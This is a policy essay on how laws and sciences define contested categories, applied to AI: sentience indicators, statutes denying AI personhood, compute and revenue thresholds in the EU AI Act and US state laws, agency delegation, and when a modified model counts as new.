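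Examining a system's architecture avoids part of the problem, because an architecture is harder to imitate than a sentence. But *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* argues that a system could have many of the indicators and still be a "perfect mirror", with an architecture like that of a conscious being but no subject to have experiences. That argument rests on a contested theory of what makes something a subject. More generally, an indicator's value depends on the theory behind it, and researchers developed most of those theories by studying people.

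The eight criteria for animal sentience are too specific when applied to AI. A language model has no nociceptors, no nerves and no body to guard, and no painkiller would affect it. It fails at least five of them whether or not it is sentient, so its low score is almost no evidence either way. Birch and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem with invertebrates. An influential list from 1991 had required opioid receptors, and they dropped that requirement because other chemicals might do the same job in a crab. They could broaden the criteria without making them easier to meet by replacing vague behavioural tests with stricter ones. This is much harder for language models, because training on human text undermines behavioural tests.

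### Settling the question by statute

Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI without applying any test. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, along with animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. In 2024 Utah barred its government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI, bodies of water, plants and the weather, among other things.

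These laws stipulate a legal status, as legislatures are entitled to do. Legal personhood is the ability to hold rights and duties, such as owning property or being sued, and it has never followed sentience closely. Companies are legal persons even though they feel nothing, and animals that can suffer, such as dogs, are not. Idaho's law denies personhood to both animals and AI, yet the state still punishes cruelty to animals. Denying AI personhood therefore leaves a legislature free to protect AI systems from cruelty later, if the evidence ever supports it. It is also meant to stop a company from blaming its software for harm that the company should pay for.

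House Bill 469, introduced in Ohio in September 2025, goes further and would declare AI systems non-sentient as well as deny them personhood. Passing the bill would not make them non-sentient, and the ban on personhood would work just as well without the declaration. If the declaration is wrong, or becomes wrong as the technology changes, officials would have to treat any evidence of suffering as legally irrelevant, and researchers would have little reason to bring it to them.

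## Writing the definition into AI law

Ohio's bill would settle a question of fact by law, but most AI legislation is more modest. Legislators describe the systems that worry them in ordinary words, then add a number so that developers can tell whether the law covers them. The number can replace the description, count as evidence that a model fits it, or narrow it, and these choices have very different effects.

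### Three definitions in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses progressively narrower categories.

| Category | What the words require | Number | Role of the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system, Article 3(1) | It infers from its input how to produce outputs | None | None |
| General-purpose AI model, Article 3(63) | Significant generality, and competence at a wide range of tasks | 10^23 operations, in guidelines | Evidence that the model fits the words |
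| General-purpose model with systemic risk, Article 51 | High-impact capabilities, or an equivalent impact | More than 10^25 operations, in the Act | A presumption that the provider can contest |

Article 3 of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with "varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness". The system must also infer from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. Most of these conditions exclude very little. "May" makes adaptiveness optional, "varying levels" sets no clear minimum, and almost any program can influence a virtual environment.

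The definition therefore depends mainly on the word "infers". A spam filter that learned from examples infers which messages are junk, while a spreadsheet that adds up a column does not infer anything. A program that fits a straight line to last year's sales to predict next year's is harder to classify. This doubt usually matters little, because most of the Act's heavier duties apply only to narrower categories.

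"General-purpose AI model" is one of those categories. Such a model must be general, competent and suitable for building into a variety of other systems. The Act gives the example of training on large amounts of data by self-supervision, in which a model learns to predict parts of its data from other parts. Because this method isn't a condition, a developer can't escape the definition by inventing a new one. Models used only for research or prototyping before release are exempt.

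The definition also leaves open how to count "distinct tasks". Translation into twenty languages could be one task or twenty.

### The Commission's test at 10^23

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) added a numerical criterion, under which a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), an earlier working paper had proposed 10^22 operations as part of a rebuttable presumption, which would have classed a model as general-purpose unless the provider could show otherwise. The final version raised the figure tenfold and made it only "indicative", so exceeding it is evidence that a model is general-purpose, but the wording of Article 3(63) remains the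 test.

Llama 3.1 405B is a clear case because its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, it generates text, and it can do many different tasks.

For a borderline case, imagine a text model with 3 billion parameters that learned from 5 trillion tokens.

```
6 × (3 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^22
```

This model's estimated training compute is 10 per cent below the 10^23 threshold. Training it on 5.6 trillion tokens would put it just over, although its abilities would hardly differ. A second estimate could also put it over, because the two usual methods of estimating compute differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average. An official would have to return to the wording of the definition and test what the model can do.

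*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a smaller or more efficient variant counts as general-purpose if the larger model it came from met the test. Two models with the same training compute and similar abilities could therefore be classified differently because of their origins.

Suppose a company trains a model that only transcribes speech, using 10^24 operations, which is above the compute threshold. The model generates text, so it meets both parts of the indicative test. But according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, specialised models for transcription, weather forecasting or games don't count as general-purpose AI models if they lack general capabilities. The output condition easily excludes many narrow models, but it can't replace a judgment about whether a model is general.

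### Presumption, rebuttal and designation

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Recital 111, in the Act's preamble, describes compute as only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

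The presumption applies only above 10^25 operations, so a model below that threshold can still have high-impact capabilities under Article 51. If a developer matched the best models with 10^24 operations, its model would meet the legal condition and the developer would have to notify the Commission. But it would have to work this out from test results, because the model's training compute would be below the threshold.

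A model can also stop meeting the definition over time while remaining above the compute threshold. Llama 3.1 405B was close to the most advanced models in 2024 and is far behind them now. Read literally, the definition of high-impact capabilities no longer fits it, but its training compute is still above 10^25. The presumption that it has those capabilities holds until the provider rebuts it or the Commission amends the threshold.

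Article 52 sets out the procedure.

1. The provider notifies the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, which can be before the model exists.
2. With the notification, the provider may argue that "exceptionally" the model presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.
3. If the provider doesn't substantiate this well enough, the Commission rejects the argument and the model stays in the category.

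Technology's Legal Edge explains that the argument has to rest on the model's capabilities. A developer whose run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations produced a mediocre model would have a good case, since it could show poor results on a range of tests. A developer with an excellent model that it considers harmless would have a much harder time, because the Act's idea of systemic risk covers foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights and "society as a whole". The developer bears the burden of proof, as under Anthropic's "cannot rule out" standard, but under the Act an outside body judges whether the developer has met it.

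The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII lists seven criteria for this, including the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, test results and the number of users. Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment" of such criteria. Unlike an m-of-n rule, the annex doesn't specify how many criteria a model must meet, and it doesn't weight them. The Commission can therefore designate a small distilled model that millions of people use, but the developer can't calculate in advance whether the Commission will do so.

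A provider with new, objective and detailed reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months. If the Commission confirms the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, left all these provisions and both definitions unchanged. It revised only one existing definition in Article 3, that of "safety component", a term used in deciding which AI systems inside products count as high-risk. A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety.

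The regulation's preamble says that the provider determines that purpose, so a manufacturer might describe software that controls the pressure in a boiler as "performance optimisation". Another new clause closes this gap by covering any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. The legislators narrowed the category by a system's purpose and then widened it by the effect of its failure, without setting a numerical threshold for either.

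### "Or" and "and" in American definitions

The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares several American attempts to define the most advanced models. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, began with a description that covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters. The models also had to perform very well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that seriously threatened security, such as helping non-experts make chemical weapons.

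The order required the Department of Commerce to write technical conditions for reporting. Until the department did so, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequences. For reporting, these placeholder thresholds replaced the order's description of covered models, so a model was covered if it exceeded the threshold, whether or not it was dangerous.

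California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, shows how much the choice between "or" and "and" can affect which models a law covers. The May version covered a model if training it took more than 10^26 operations *or* if it could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. The final version covered a model if training it took more than 10^26 operations *and* cost more than $100 million. The models below are invented, and the comparison leaves out separate rules on fine-tuned models.

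| Model | May version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 operations, as capable as a 10^26 model of 2024 | Covered | Not covered |
| 2 × 10^26 operations, cost $60 million | Covered | Not covered |
| 2 × 10^26 operations, cost $150 million | Covered | Covered |

The "or" was meant to cover efficient models that the definition would otherwise miss as methods improved, while the "and" was meant to keep developers with modest budgets exempt as computing became cheaper. From 2027, a state agency could have updated the compute figure, but only the legislature could have changed the cost figure.

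The institute thought the cost condition changed nothing at first, because a run of 10^26 operations already cost more than $100 million. Heim and Koessler estimated that such a run cost about $70 million. If that is right, the condition would have exempted runs of up to about 1.4 × 10^26 operations from the start. Cost is also harder to check than compute, because it depends on market prices and the bill let developers make their own reasonable assessment of it.

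California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, and New York's amended RAISE Act apply the money test to the company, not the model.

| Law | Compute figure | Company's annual revenue | Duties triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Any | Publish a report with each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million | The above, plus publish and follow a safety framework |
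| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours |

Revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a company's models are, though it is a reasonable guide to whether the company can afford to comply. A start-up that had raised $2 billion from investors but sold nothing could train the same model as an established company and have fewer legal obligations. California's law does count the revenue of affiliated companies together, so a large developer can't stay below the threshold by moving its research into a subsidiary.

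SB 53 also uses numbers to describe the harm. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These figures specify how large the harm must be, but not how likely.

### Other elements of a definition

A definition can be based on technical inputs such as compute, parameter count and the size of the training data. A definition based on capability keeps its meaning as methods improve, but officials need a finished model to test, so it suits rules about release better than rules about development. A definition based on risk could exempt a capable model that is demonstrably safe, but risk is harder to measure than capability.

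The context in which people use a model can supplement these elements. A model that only the military uses creates different risks from one on every phone. The institute doubts that context alone could define the category, because context typically gives too little information about a model's risks.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* also discusses defining frontier models by whether regulators understand them yet. American chemicals law works this way. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies have made in the United States, and any substance not on the list is "new" and needs permission. A similar list of familiar AI models would keep the "frontier" category up to date, since each model would leave the category once officials knew its risks.

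The analogy is imperfect, however, because a chemical is the same substance whoever makes it, while an AI developer can change a model substantially and keep its name. Somebody would have to decide how large a change makes a model new, which is another vague question.

### What to leave to an agency

Legislators can put a general description in the statute and let an agency set the figures. Agencies usually have more expertise and can act faster, but American courts have become less willing to accept agencies' definitions.

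A dispute about electric motors illustrates the change. A federal energy law covered "small electric motors", but its definition left the upper limit unclear. In 2010 the Department of Energy set the range at 0.25 to 3 horsepower. A trade association sued, arguing that motors of more than 1 horsepower weren't small. In 2011 a court found the law ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, which was enough to uphold the definition under Chevron deference, the doctrine of the time.

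In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court abolished that doctrine. A judge hearing the case today would probably decide for herself which reading of "small" best fits the statute. An agency that interpreted "frontier model" as "more than 10^26 operations" could face the same challenge.

Congress can largely avoid the problem by explicitly authorising an agency to define the term, but it still has to decide how much authority to give. If the statute lets the agency change only the compute figure, the agency can't switch to another measure when compute stops tracking capability. But if the agency can regulate whatever it considers "frontier", opponents can argue that Congress has given away its power to make law.

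When Congress makes such delegations, it must supply an "intelligible principle", which is easy to do. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for failing this test only in 1935. The Court kept the test in 2025, although some justices want a stricter one. It also expects clear authorisation when an agency claims power over a question of great economic and political importance.

A sensible statute would set out the purpose, the consequences and the permitted kinds of evidence, and leave the figures and the choice of tests to the agency. The agency could then replace a measure that no longer works without deciding for itself what the law is meant to prevent.

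### Fair notice

The U.S. Constitution also limits how vague a statute can be. Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, which courts base on the guarantee of due process, a law is invalid if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids or if it is so open-ended that officials can enforce it arbitrarily.

Courts apply the doctrine most strictly to criminal laws and to laws that restrict speech. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court said it gives more latitude to economic regulation because businesses can be expected to consult the law before they act, and may be able to ask the authorities what it means. The Court added that a law is less open to a vagueness challenge if it punishes only people who knew what they were doing.

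Borderline cases alone don't make a law invalid, since most statutes have them. *Johnson v. United States* (2015) concerned a law that lengthened prison sentences for people with earlier convictions for violent felonies. One clause counted as a violent felony any crime that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Judges had to imagine an ordinary case of the crime, estimate its risk, and decide whether that risk was serious enough, without looking at what the defendant had actually done. The Court struck the clause down because both the imagined case and the required level of risk were uncertain. It didn't object to laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what someone actually did.

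This suggests that a capability-based definition doesn't need a number, but should refer to a real model under stated conditions. The May version of SB 1047 instead compared new models with a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but according to the institute, the most capable models at the time had used 5 × 10^25 or fewer. A developer would have had to estimate the performance of a model that apparently didn't exist. A court might still have upheld the clause as business regulation, particularly since it referred to commonly used benchmarks, but naming an existing model would have avoided the problem.

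Anthropic's phrase "serious potential for catastrophic damages" closely resembles the wording that the Supreme Court found too vague in *Johnson*. The vagueness doctrine doesn't apply to a company's own policy, but a legislature that copied the phrase into a criminal law would be wise to specify which model counts as the baseline, which tests apply and what the developer has to know. Letting developers ask for a binding answer before release would also help.

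### The number and the harm

Any single numerical threshold excludes some dangerous models. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model even if it could help someone cause a catastrophe. Its developer knows for certain that the definition doesn't cover the model, but the duties the law places on frontier models do nothing to protect the public from it.

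The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act include an example of the opposite approach, a ban on AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban takes effect on 2 December 2026. It applies to providers that intend this use, and to providers that lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards when such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result. A compute threshold would be useless here because small models can make these images.

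The ban targets the harm directly, but a provider whose filter stops 99 per cent of attempts can't be sure that this is enough. The preamble helps by listing possible safeguards, such as cleaning the training data and filtering outputs. It treats them as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood, but "sufficiently" is also vague.

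SB 53 uses numerical thresholds for compute and revenue to determine which companies must prepare for a catastrophe, and a standard describing the harm to determine what they must prepare for. Few companies will have to ask a lawyer whether they are covered, but the law does not cover a dangerous model below the threshold. The AI Act lets the Commission designate such a model for extra duties, if it finds the model in time. A legislature could make this kind of power fairer by starting the extra duties only when the agency notifies the developer. Nobody would then be punished for failing to predict the decision, but the developer might already have published the model's files before being notified.

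## Extending a definition to new cases in science and law

Drafters write a definition for the cases they know. When someone builds or discovers something that the definition classifies badly, the drafters can keep the boundary, move it, add a category, or change the concept. The table applies these options to the AI Act's presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 operations.

| Option | What it would mean here | Main cost |
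|---|---|---|
| Keep the line | Leave 10^25 in place and deal with odd cases one by one | The category fills up with ordinary models |
| Move it | Raise the figure to 10^26 | Models between the two figures lose the presumption |
| Add a category | Create a higher tier for "severe" systemic risk | Another boundary to dispute |
| Change the concept | Define the category by something other than compute | Every developer has to work out again where it stands |

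A lobbying submission in the Bundestag lobby register asks for the second option, and the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI technical state of play* proposes the third. EU legislators have already added a category once. CERRE (2025) explains that they had built the Act around AI systems and the contexts in which people use them, then added a parallel regime for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared during negotiations.

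### More cases, less content

In 1970 the political scientist Giovanni Sartori warned his colleagues against "conceptual stretching". They were applying vocabulary developed for Western countries to the whole world. Sartori argued that a concept normally loses content as it covers more cases. Suppose "democracy" requires free elections, a free press and independent courts. A researcher who wants to include a country without independent courts can openly drop that requirement for every country. She stretches the concept if she includes the country but still writes as if all democracies had independent courts.

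David Collier and James Mahon replied in 1993 that a case can fit a family-resemblance concept without having every feature. If a democracy needs only two of the three features, the new country qualifies and the courts stay on the list of features. A researcher who applied Sartori's advice too strictly might abandon a useful category because one case lacked one feature. But under the looser rule, a reader who learns that a country is a democracy can no longer infer that it has any particular feature.

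Collier and Mahon also discuss concepts with a central case and variants that each lack some of its features. A foster mother, for example, raises a child she did not give birth to, and a birth mother may not raise her child. Adding an adjective to such a concept can therefore either narrow or widen it. "Parliamentary" adds a condition to "democracy" and so covers fewer countries, whereas "illiberal" removes one and covers more. An official who reads "limited general-purpose model" would need to know whether "limited" adds a condition or removes one.

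Legislators can extend a word well beyond its ordinary meaning by writing a definition into the law. California's wildlife code defines "fish" to include invertebrates, and in 2022 an appeal court held that the state could therefore protect four species of bumblebee under a law on endangered fish and other animals. The result probably served the law's purpose, but few farmers would have thought to check the definition of "fish" for rules about bees.

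Michael Dummett's "indefinite extensibility" is a separate, mathematical idea. It applies to concepts such as "ordinal number", where any definite collection of instances can be used to define another instance outside that collection.

### What counts as a planet

In 2005 astronomers announced the discovery of Eris, a body beyond Neptune that seemed to be larger than Pluto. (Later measurements made it slightly smaller but heavier.) If Pluto was a planet, Eris had at least as good a claim, and more bodies like it were likely to turn up. The International Astronomical Union first considered a draft that would have raised the number of planets from nine to twelve. In August 2006 its members instead voted for a definition with three conditions. A planet in our solar system

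1. orbits the Sun;
2. has enough mass for its own gravity to pull it into a nearly round shape;
3. has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit.

Pluto and Eris have not cleared the neighbourhood around their orbits, which is the third condition in the International Astronomical Union's definition of a planet. The union therefore put them in a new category, "dwarf planet", and its members rejected a proposal to make dwarf planets a kind of planet. "Dwarf" thus marks a missing condition, as "illiberal" does in "illiberal democracy".

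The third condition in the definition of a planet, that it has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit, caused most of the argument. Alan Stern, who led a space mission to Pluto, objected that asteroids share Jupiter's orbit and cross Earth's, so on a strict reading those planets haven't cleared their neighbourhoods either. Defenders replied that "cleared" means something like "dominates". In 2006 Steven Soter proposed a way to measure this, which was to divide a body's mass by the combined mass of everything else in its orbital zone. The result is about 1.7 million for Earth and 5,000 for Mars, but only 0.33 for the asteroid Ceres and 0.08 for Pluto. Soter put the cut-off at 100, though any figure between 1 and 1,000 would pick out the same eight planets. The vague wording does no harm because no known body in the solar system falls in that range. AI regulators rarely have such a gap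 to work with, since models' compute and test scores tend to fill the range around any threshold.

A better measure doesn't answer the objection that the condition depends on where a body is. Jean-Luc Margot proposed a formula in 2015 that estimates whether a body could clear its orbit. For something that orbits the Sun, with M as its mass in Earth masses and a as its distance in Earth–Sun distances, it is

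```
score = 807 × M / a^(9/8)        (planet if the score is above 1)

Earth:                  807 × 1 / 1            = 807
Mars:                   807 × 0.107 / 1.61     =  54
Mars at distance 60:    807 × 0.107 / 100      =   0.86
```

The same ball of rock would be a planet where Mars is now and a dwarf planet beyond Pluto. That distinction is reasonable for someone who studies how solar systems form, because orbits matter a great deal in that work. A geologist who compares volcanoes and ice may prefer a definition based on roundness alone, which would add Pluto, our Moon and more than a hundred other bodies.

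The 2006 definition doesn't apply to planets orbiting other stars, of which astronomers have confirmed more than 6,000. The union has a separate working definition for them, based mainly on mass, with an upper limit of about 13 times Jupiter's. Astronomers usually can't see whether such a distant body is round or has cleared its orbit. In 2024 Margot and two colleagues proposed one definition for all planets, with a minimum mass of 10^23 kilograms in place of roundness. Researchers have kept discovering planets despite having no common definition.

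### Living with several kinds of species

Biologists have long worked without a single agreed definition of a species. In 1942, Ernst Mayr defined a species as a group of populations that can interbreed in nature but not with other groups. This works well for most birds and mammals, but not for bacteria, which reproduce by dividing, or for fossils. Other biologists define a species as the smallest group with a shared ancestry and a distinctive trait, or as a group that occupies its own ecological niche. By the late 1990s, a review had listed more than twenty definitions.

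How biologists define a species affects how many they count. Agapow and colleagues found in 2004 that when biologists reclassified a group of organisms by ancestry and distinctive traits, the number of species rose by about 49 per cent on average. A biologist can state which definition she used, and readers who prefer another can recount from her data. Two teams can use different definitions for decades because neither has to act on the other's answer.

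A court has to give a single verdict on whether a developer may cut down a particular wood, and the developer needs to know the answer beforehand. Agapow and colleagues estimated that adopting the ancestry definition could raise the cost of recovering America's listed species from $4.6 billion to $7.6 billion, even though no more animals would be in danger. The US Endangered Species Act partly avoids the dispute by defining "species" to include subspecies and distinct populations of vertebrates, so officials can protect a population of wolves without asking biologists whether it is a species.

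Different statutes can define the same word differently, as long as each duty has one definition at any given time. "Child" may mean someone under 18 in one statute and someone under 14 in another. The remaining problem is how to change a duty's definition when new cases arise.

### A minister who can add animals

The UK's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 defines "animal" as any vertebrate other than a human being, any cephalopod and any decapod. This follows what Birch and colleagues recommended in their review. The Act also lets a minister add invertebrates "of any description" by regulations, if both Houses of Parliament approve. This is a Henry VIII clause, a provision that lets a minister amend an Act of Parliament without a new Act.

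The British law on animal experiments originally covered only vertebrates. In 1993 ministers extended it to a single other species, the common octopus, and it later covered all living cephalopods. The first extension protected the species scientists knew most about but left out its close relatives. The 2022 Act avoids this problem by naming whole groups.

The broad definition is easier to accept because its consequences are mild. The Act creates no offences, so adding bees to the list would not expose beekeepers to fines under it. It sets up a committee that can report on whether the government has paid proper attention to how a policy might harm animals' welfare, and a minister must respond to Parliament.

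A minister can use this power to add animals but not to remove them, so better evidence can only widen the category. The minister can add only invertebrates, so Parliament would have to pass a new Act to cover an AI system, even if researchers found overwhelming evidence that it suffers.

The 2022 Act also doesn't specify what evidence a minister needs. Under the Animal Welfare Act 2006, which punishes cruelty to vertebrates, ministers can extend protection to invertebrates only if scientific evidence convinces them that the animals can experience pain or suffering. That condition ties any extension to the reason for having the category, and a legislature could use similar wording for AI.

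### A figure that the Commission must update

The AI Act imposes a duty, whereas the UK Act gives a choice. Under Article 51, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the compute threshold "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art. The Commission uses delegated acts to change details of an EU law. They take effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, which they can extend to six. Because the phrase "when necessary" sets no date, the Commission largely decides when its duty arises.

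The Commission has been slow to decide whether to update the threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief member states on its plans that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their firms, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In February 2026, an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). But in April the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although dozens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

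July's amendments to the Act, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), did not change the figure of 10^25. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that in October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, defended the Act's ability to keep up with new developments and pointed to the advice of a panel of 60 scientists. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists advice on how to classify models among that panel's tasks, so the Commission has access to expertise. In late November 2026 the Commission's website still gave 10^25, in a text that includes amendments up to 27 July, so the figure that legislators agreed in 2023 apparently still stood at the start of December.

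In its 2025 guidelines, which PPC Land (2025) reproduces, the Commission writes that "high-impact capabilities" does not refer to a fixed level, because the most advanced models keep improving. A provider whose model has fallen behind can contest the presumption that it has these capabilities, but the provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. Even if the Commission accepts it, the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially. These individual decisions can correct an outdated threshold for a few models, but for a hundred models they would take up much of the time that a threshold is supposed to save.

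The delay has mattered more since 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine these providers. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Legislators can also keep a definition and postpone the obligations it triggers, as they did in July for high-risk AI systems. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that those amendments are mostly cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time. Postponement does help if officials use the time to fix the definition.

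### An annual review in California

Unlike Article 51, California's SB 53 sets a date for reviewing its definitions. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consider how early a developer could find out whether the law covers it, and whether the answer would be simple and easy to verify. It can only make recommendations, so the 10^26 figure stays until the legislature amends it.

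| | UK sentience Act | AI Act, Article 51 | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts a change | A minister | The Commission | The Department of Technology |
| When | At any time, or never | "When necessary" | Every year |
| What it can do | Add invertebrates | Amend the compute figure and add benchmarks | Recommend new definitions |
| Who can stop it | Either House of Parliament | The European Parliament or the Council | The legislature, by doing nothing |

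Each arrangement can fail through inaction, but inaction would be easier to see in California, because the department has to make a recommendation even if it wants no change. The EU could copy this by requiring the Commission to publish a reasoned decision every January on whether the 10^25 threshold still works. This would not give the Commission any new power.

### When a modified model is a new model

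AI developers also change existing models, and somebody has to decide when a changed model counts as a new one that brings separate legal duties. The Act's rules on high-risk systems use the concept of "substantial modification", which depends partly on whether a change alters the system's intended purpose. This concept doesn't transfer to general-purpose models because they have no single intended purpose.

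How the Commission treats a changed model depends on who changes it. Under its guidelines, a model's life begins with the main training run, and anything its provider does afterwards produces the same model. Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used for the original. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, that company then normally has to document only its own changes and the new training data. Technology's Legal Edge adds that the underlying question is whether the change is "significant", which officials assess case by case.

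The same extra training creates a new model in one company and not in another, which looks inconsistent but makes more sense as a rule about responsibility. The original provider of a model with systemic risk already has to assess it throughout its life, so the public gains little from counting a new version as a new model. When another company makes the change, someone has to be responsible for work that the original provider never saw.

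The rule works less well where a duty depends on a date. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Read literally, the guidelines would let a provider keep improving a model released in July 2025 and still use the later deadline.

The one-third threshold is high. To reach it with Llama 3.1 405B, another company would have to use about 1.3 × 10^25 operations to modify the model, more than enough to trigger the presumption of systemic risk for a model trained from scratch. An earlier proposal, which Pinsent Masons describes, set the threshold at a third of 10^22 operations regardless of the original model's size. That is about 3,800 times lower than the one-third threshold for Llama. The proposal would have covered a great deal of routine fine-tuning, whereas the Commission intends the final rule to cover very little.

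The rule also has an odd effect when the original provider keeps its compute secret. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a company that can't find out or estimate the original model's compute should use a third of 10^25 operations as the threshold for models with systemic risk. Suppose a company spends 5 × 10^24 operations modifying a model as large as Llama whose compute is secret. It counts as a provider under the fallback threshold, but would not if it knew the original model's compute.

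### Measuring the change in behaviour

Compute is again a proxy, this time for how much a model has changed. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) look for a better measure than compute in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, another study for the Joint Research Centre. They point out that no objective fact settles when an altered model becomes a distinct one, and compare this to the old puzzle of whether a ship is still the same after someone has replaced every plank.

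Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer to test the original and modified versions of a model in the four domains used to identify general-purpose models, and add up the absolute differences. If the original scores 4, 4, 4 and 4 and the modified version scores 4.5, 4, 4 and 3.7, the distance is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. The modified version would count as new if the distance exceeded some cut-off. They don't propose a specific cut-off, because they consider it a policy choice.

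A second method compares answers to individual questions, because two models can have the same scores and make different mistakes. It corrects for agreement by chance:

```
similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

Suppose two models each get 80 per cent of a set of four-option questions right. They would agree about 65 per cent of the time by chance. If they actually agree 90 per cent of the time, their similarity is (0.90 − 0.65) / 0.35, or about 0.71. This method can detect a narrow change, for example in chemistry, but the result depends heavily on which questions the evaluator chooses. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore prefer the four domains for a category about breadth.

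Either method would detect some changes that a compute rule misses. A developer can shrink a model by storing its numbers less precisely, which takes almost no training compute but may make the model worse. Removing an ability is also much easier than adding one, so equal amounts of compute can have very different effects. The four domains would miss some changes too. A company might, with little compute, train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the model's reading and logic scores would hardly change. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding measures of what a model tends to do, but leave this to later work.

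Testing every modified model would be burdensome, and the one-third threshold is far easier to apply. But the threshold will have no experimental support until someone runs the experiments that Pacchiardi and colleagues propose. Researchers would apply common kinds of modification in controlled amounts, measure how much behaviour changes, and check whether compute or another easily obtained measure predicts the change.

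### Small changes that add up

Both approaches run into the sorites paradox. Suppose the cut-off for a new model is a distance of 2 points, and a company releases updates that each raise one domain by 0.25 points. An evaluator who compares each update only with the previous version will never classify one as a new model, even though the ninth is 2.25 points from the original.

The compute rule has the same weakness. Ten companies could modify a model in turn, each with 30 per cent of the original compute. If each counts only its own work, none becomes a provider, although together they have used three times as much compute as the original.

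An evaluator can stop the series by comparing every version with the original. In the example, the ninth update would then create a new model, which would become the baseline for later updates. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour adding up the differences partly because the distances of successive steps also add up, as long as each ability moves in one direction. A company could then keep a running total. But if one update raised a score by 1.25 and the next lowered it by the same amount, the total would be 2.5 even though the model was back where it started, so comparing directly with the original is safer.

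The ninth update is no more important than the eighth, but the baseline gives officials a definite place to stop, as an age limit does. The choice of baseline needs the same kind of defence as the choice of an age limit.

Measurement error makes this harder. If each domain score has a standard error of 0.3, as in the earlier example, the total distance between two tests of an unchanged model would average about 1.35 points, because errors in either direction add to the distance. The test couldn't detect an update of 0.25. The evaluator would have to set the cut-off well above 1.35 or test each version many times.

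According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a high-risk system already in use when the postponed rules start to apply generally falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. A company could try to stay outside those rules indefinitely by making many small changes and comparing each version only with the last. Regulators could prevent this by comparing every version with the design on the start date.

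### Notice and delegated power

A threshold can change and still be predictable if people know when and how it will change. Legislators could, for example, have multiplied the EU threshold by four every year from 2023. Developers would have known every future figure, but the threshold would have reached 6.4 × 10^26 by 2026 even if models below it had become dangerous. A fixed formula gives good notice but responds poorly to unexpected developments, which are the main reason to update a definition.

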